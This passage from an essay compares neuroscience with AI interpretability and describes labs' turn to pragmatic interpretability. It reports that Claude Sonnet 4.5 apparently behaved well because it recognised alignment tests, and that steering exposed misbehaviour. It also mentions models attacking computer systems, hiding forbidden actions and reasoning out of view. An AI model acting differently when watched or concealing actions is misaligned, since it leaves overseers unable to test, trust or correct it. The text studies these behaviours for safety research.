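Iris van Rooij and colleagues raised a different objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They reject what they call makeism, which includes the belief that anyone able to build a system with human cognition could thereby explain human cognition. They also offer a proof that learning to imitate human behaviour from examples, even approximately, is computationally intractable. They argue that today's systems are at best decoys, and that treating them as copies of ourselves distorts our idea of what a mind is.

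The proof is the weaker part of their argument. Like the hardness results for finding circuits, it concerns the worst case, and actual human behaviour may be far easier to learn. The point about explanation doesn't depend on the proof. Parents create new minds without learning how minds work, and engineers can similarly train a network without learning how it works, as the existence of interpretability research shows.

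However, this objection mostly doesn't apply to interpretability. Researchers who trace how a model keeps track of who lives in which city aren't claiming that building a model is enough to understand it. They would be making the mistake van Rooij and colleagues describe only if they took the result as an account of people without testing it on people.

### Explanations for a purpose

All these proposals assume that there is one correct account of a system. Some philosophers think that what counts as a good explanation depends on the question. Suppose someone asks why Claude completed the Dallas sentence with "Austin". If they want to know why it didn't say "Sacramento", the answer is that the Texas features were active. If they want to know why it named a city at all, the answer involves the features for naming a capital. A developer who wants to know why this model gets the answer right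 and an older one didn't may need to know about the training data, which a circuit diagram wouldn't show.

On this view, asking for a single science of brains and networks is a bit like asking for a single map of London. A neurologist wants to know which operation will spare a patient's speech, an AI company wants to know whether its model is hiding something, and there is no reason the same description should suit both. Purpose does seem to determine which facts a description should include, but it doesn't determine what the facts are. If two accounts of the Dallas sentence predict different answers when someone suppresses the Texas features, they can't both be right, whatever their users want them for.

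### What researchers are doing in practice

Citations give some idea of how much neuroscience and AI have already merged. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte reports from a citation analysis that the connection between them is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, and much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks that the way recent successful AI systems work owes surprisingly little to neuroscience. This looks more like two fields borrowing from each other than like one field, although a study of AI as a whole may miss what is happening in a small area such as interpretability.

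Two of the best-known interpretability teams have become less interested in complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure their progress on proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal. If success on a test wouldn't convince them that they were closer to the goal, they look for another test.

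The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda emphasises that this took only a very simple form of steering and no deep understanding of the model.

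Nanda's team had also spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, but felt it learned little until it put them to use. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept researchers could already name. They might therefore be more useful to psychologists who want new hypotheses about people than to safety teams.

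Critics worry about what this approach will leave undone. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that requiring researchers to beat simple baselines on a task selects for work that beats the baselines, whether or not it produces understanding. The DeepMind team still allows curiosity-driven projects, but Nanda aims to check after about two weeks whether an exploratory project has found anything that an objective task can confirm, and two weeks is little time to develop a theory of the mind.

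Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026 and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is that some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know what led to this. If the large laboratories no longer plan to break whole models down into parts, they are less likely to produce the complete list of parts that Michaud's theory needs.

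They may still help with shared concepts. Alongside the safety work, Lindsey's team is starting research that describes model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". To investigate why a model covered something up, researchers have to ask what it was trying to do and what it knew at the time, as well as which features were active. Psychologists ask the first two questions about people and have learned not to rely on the person's own answer.
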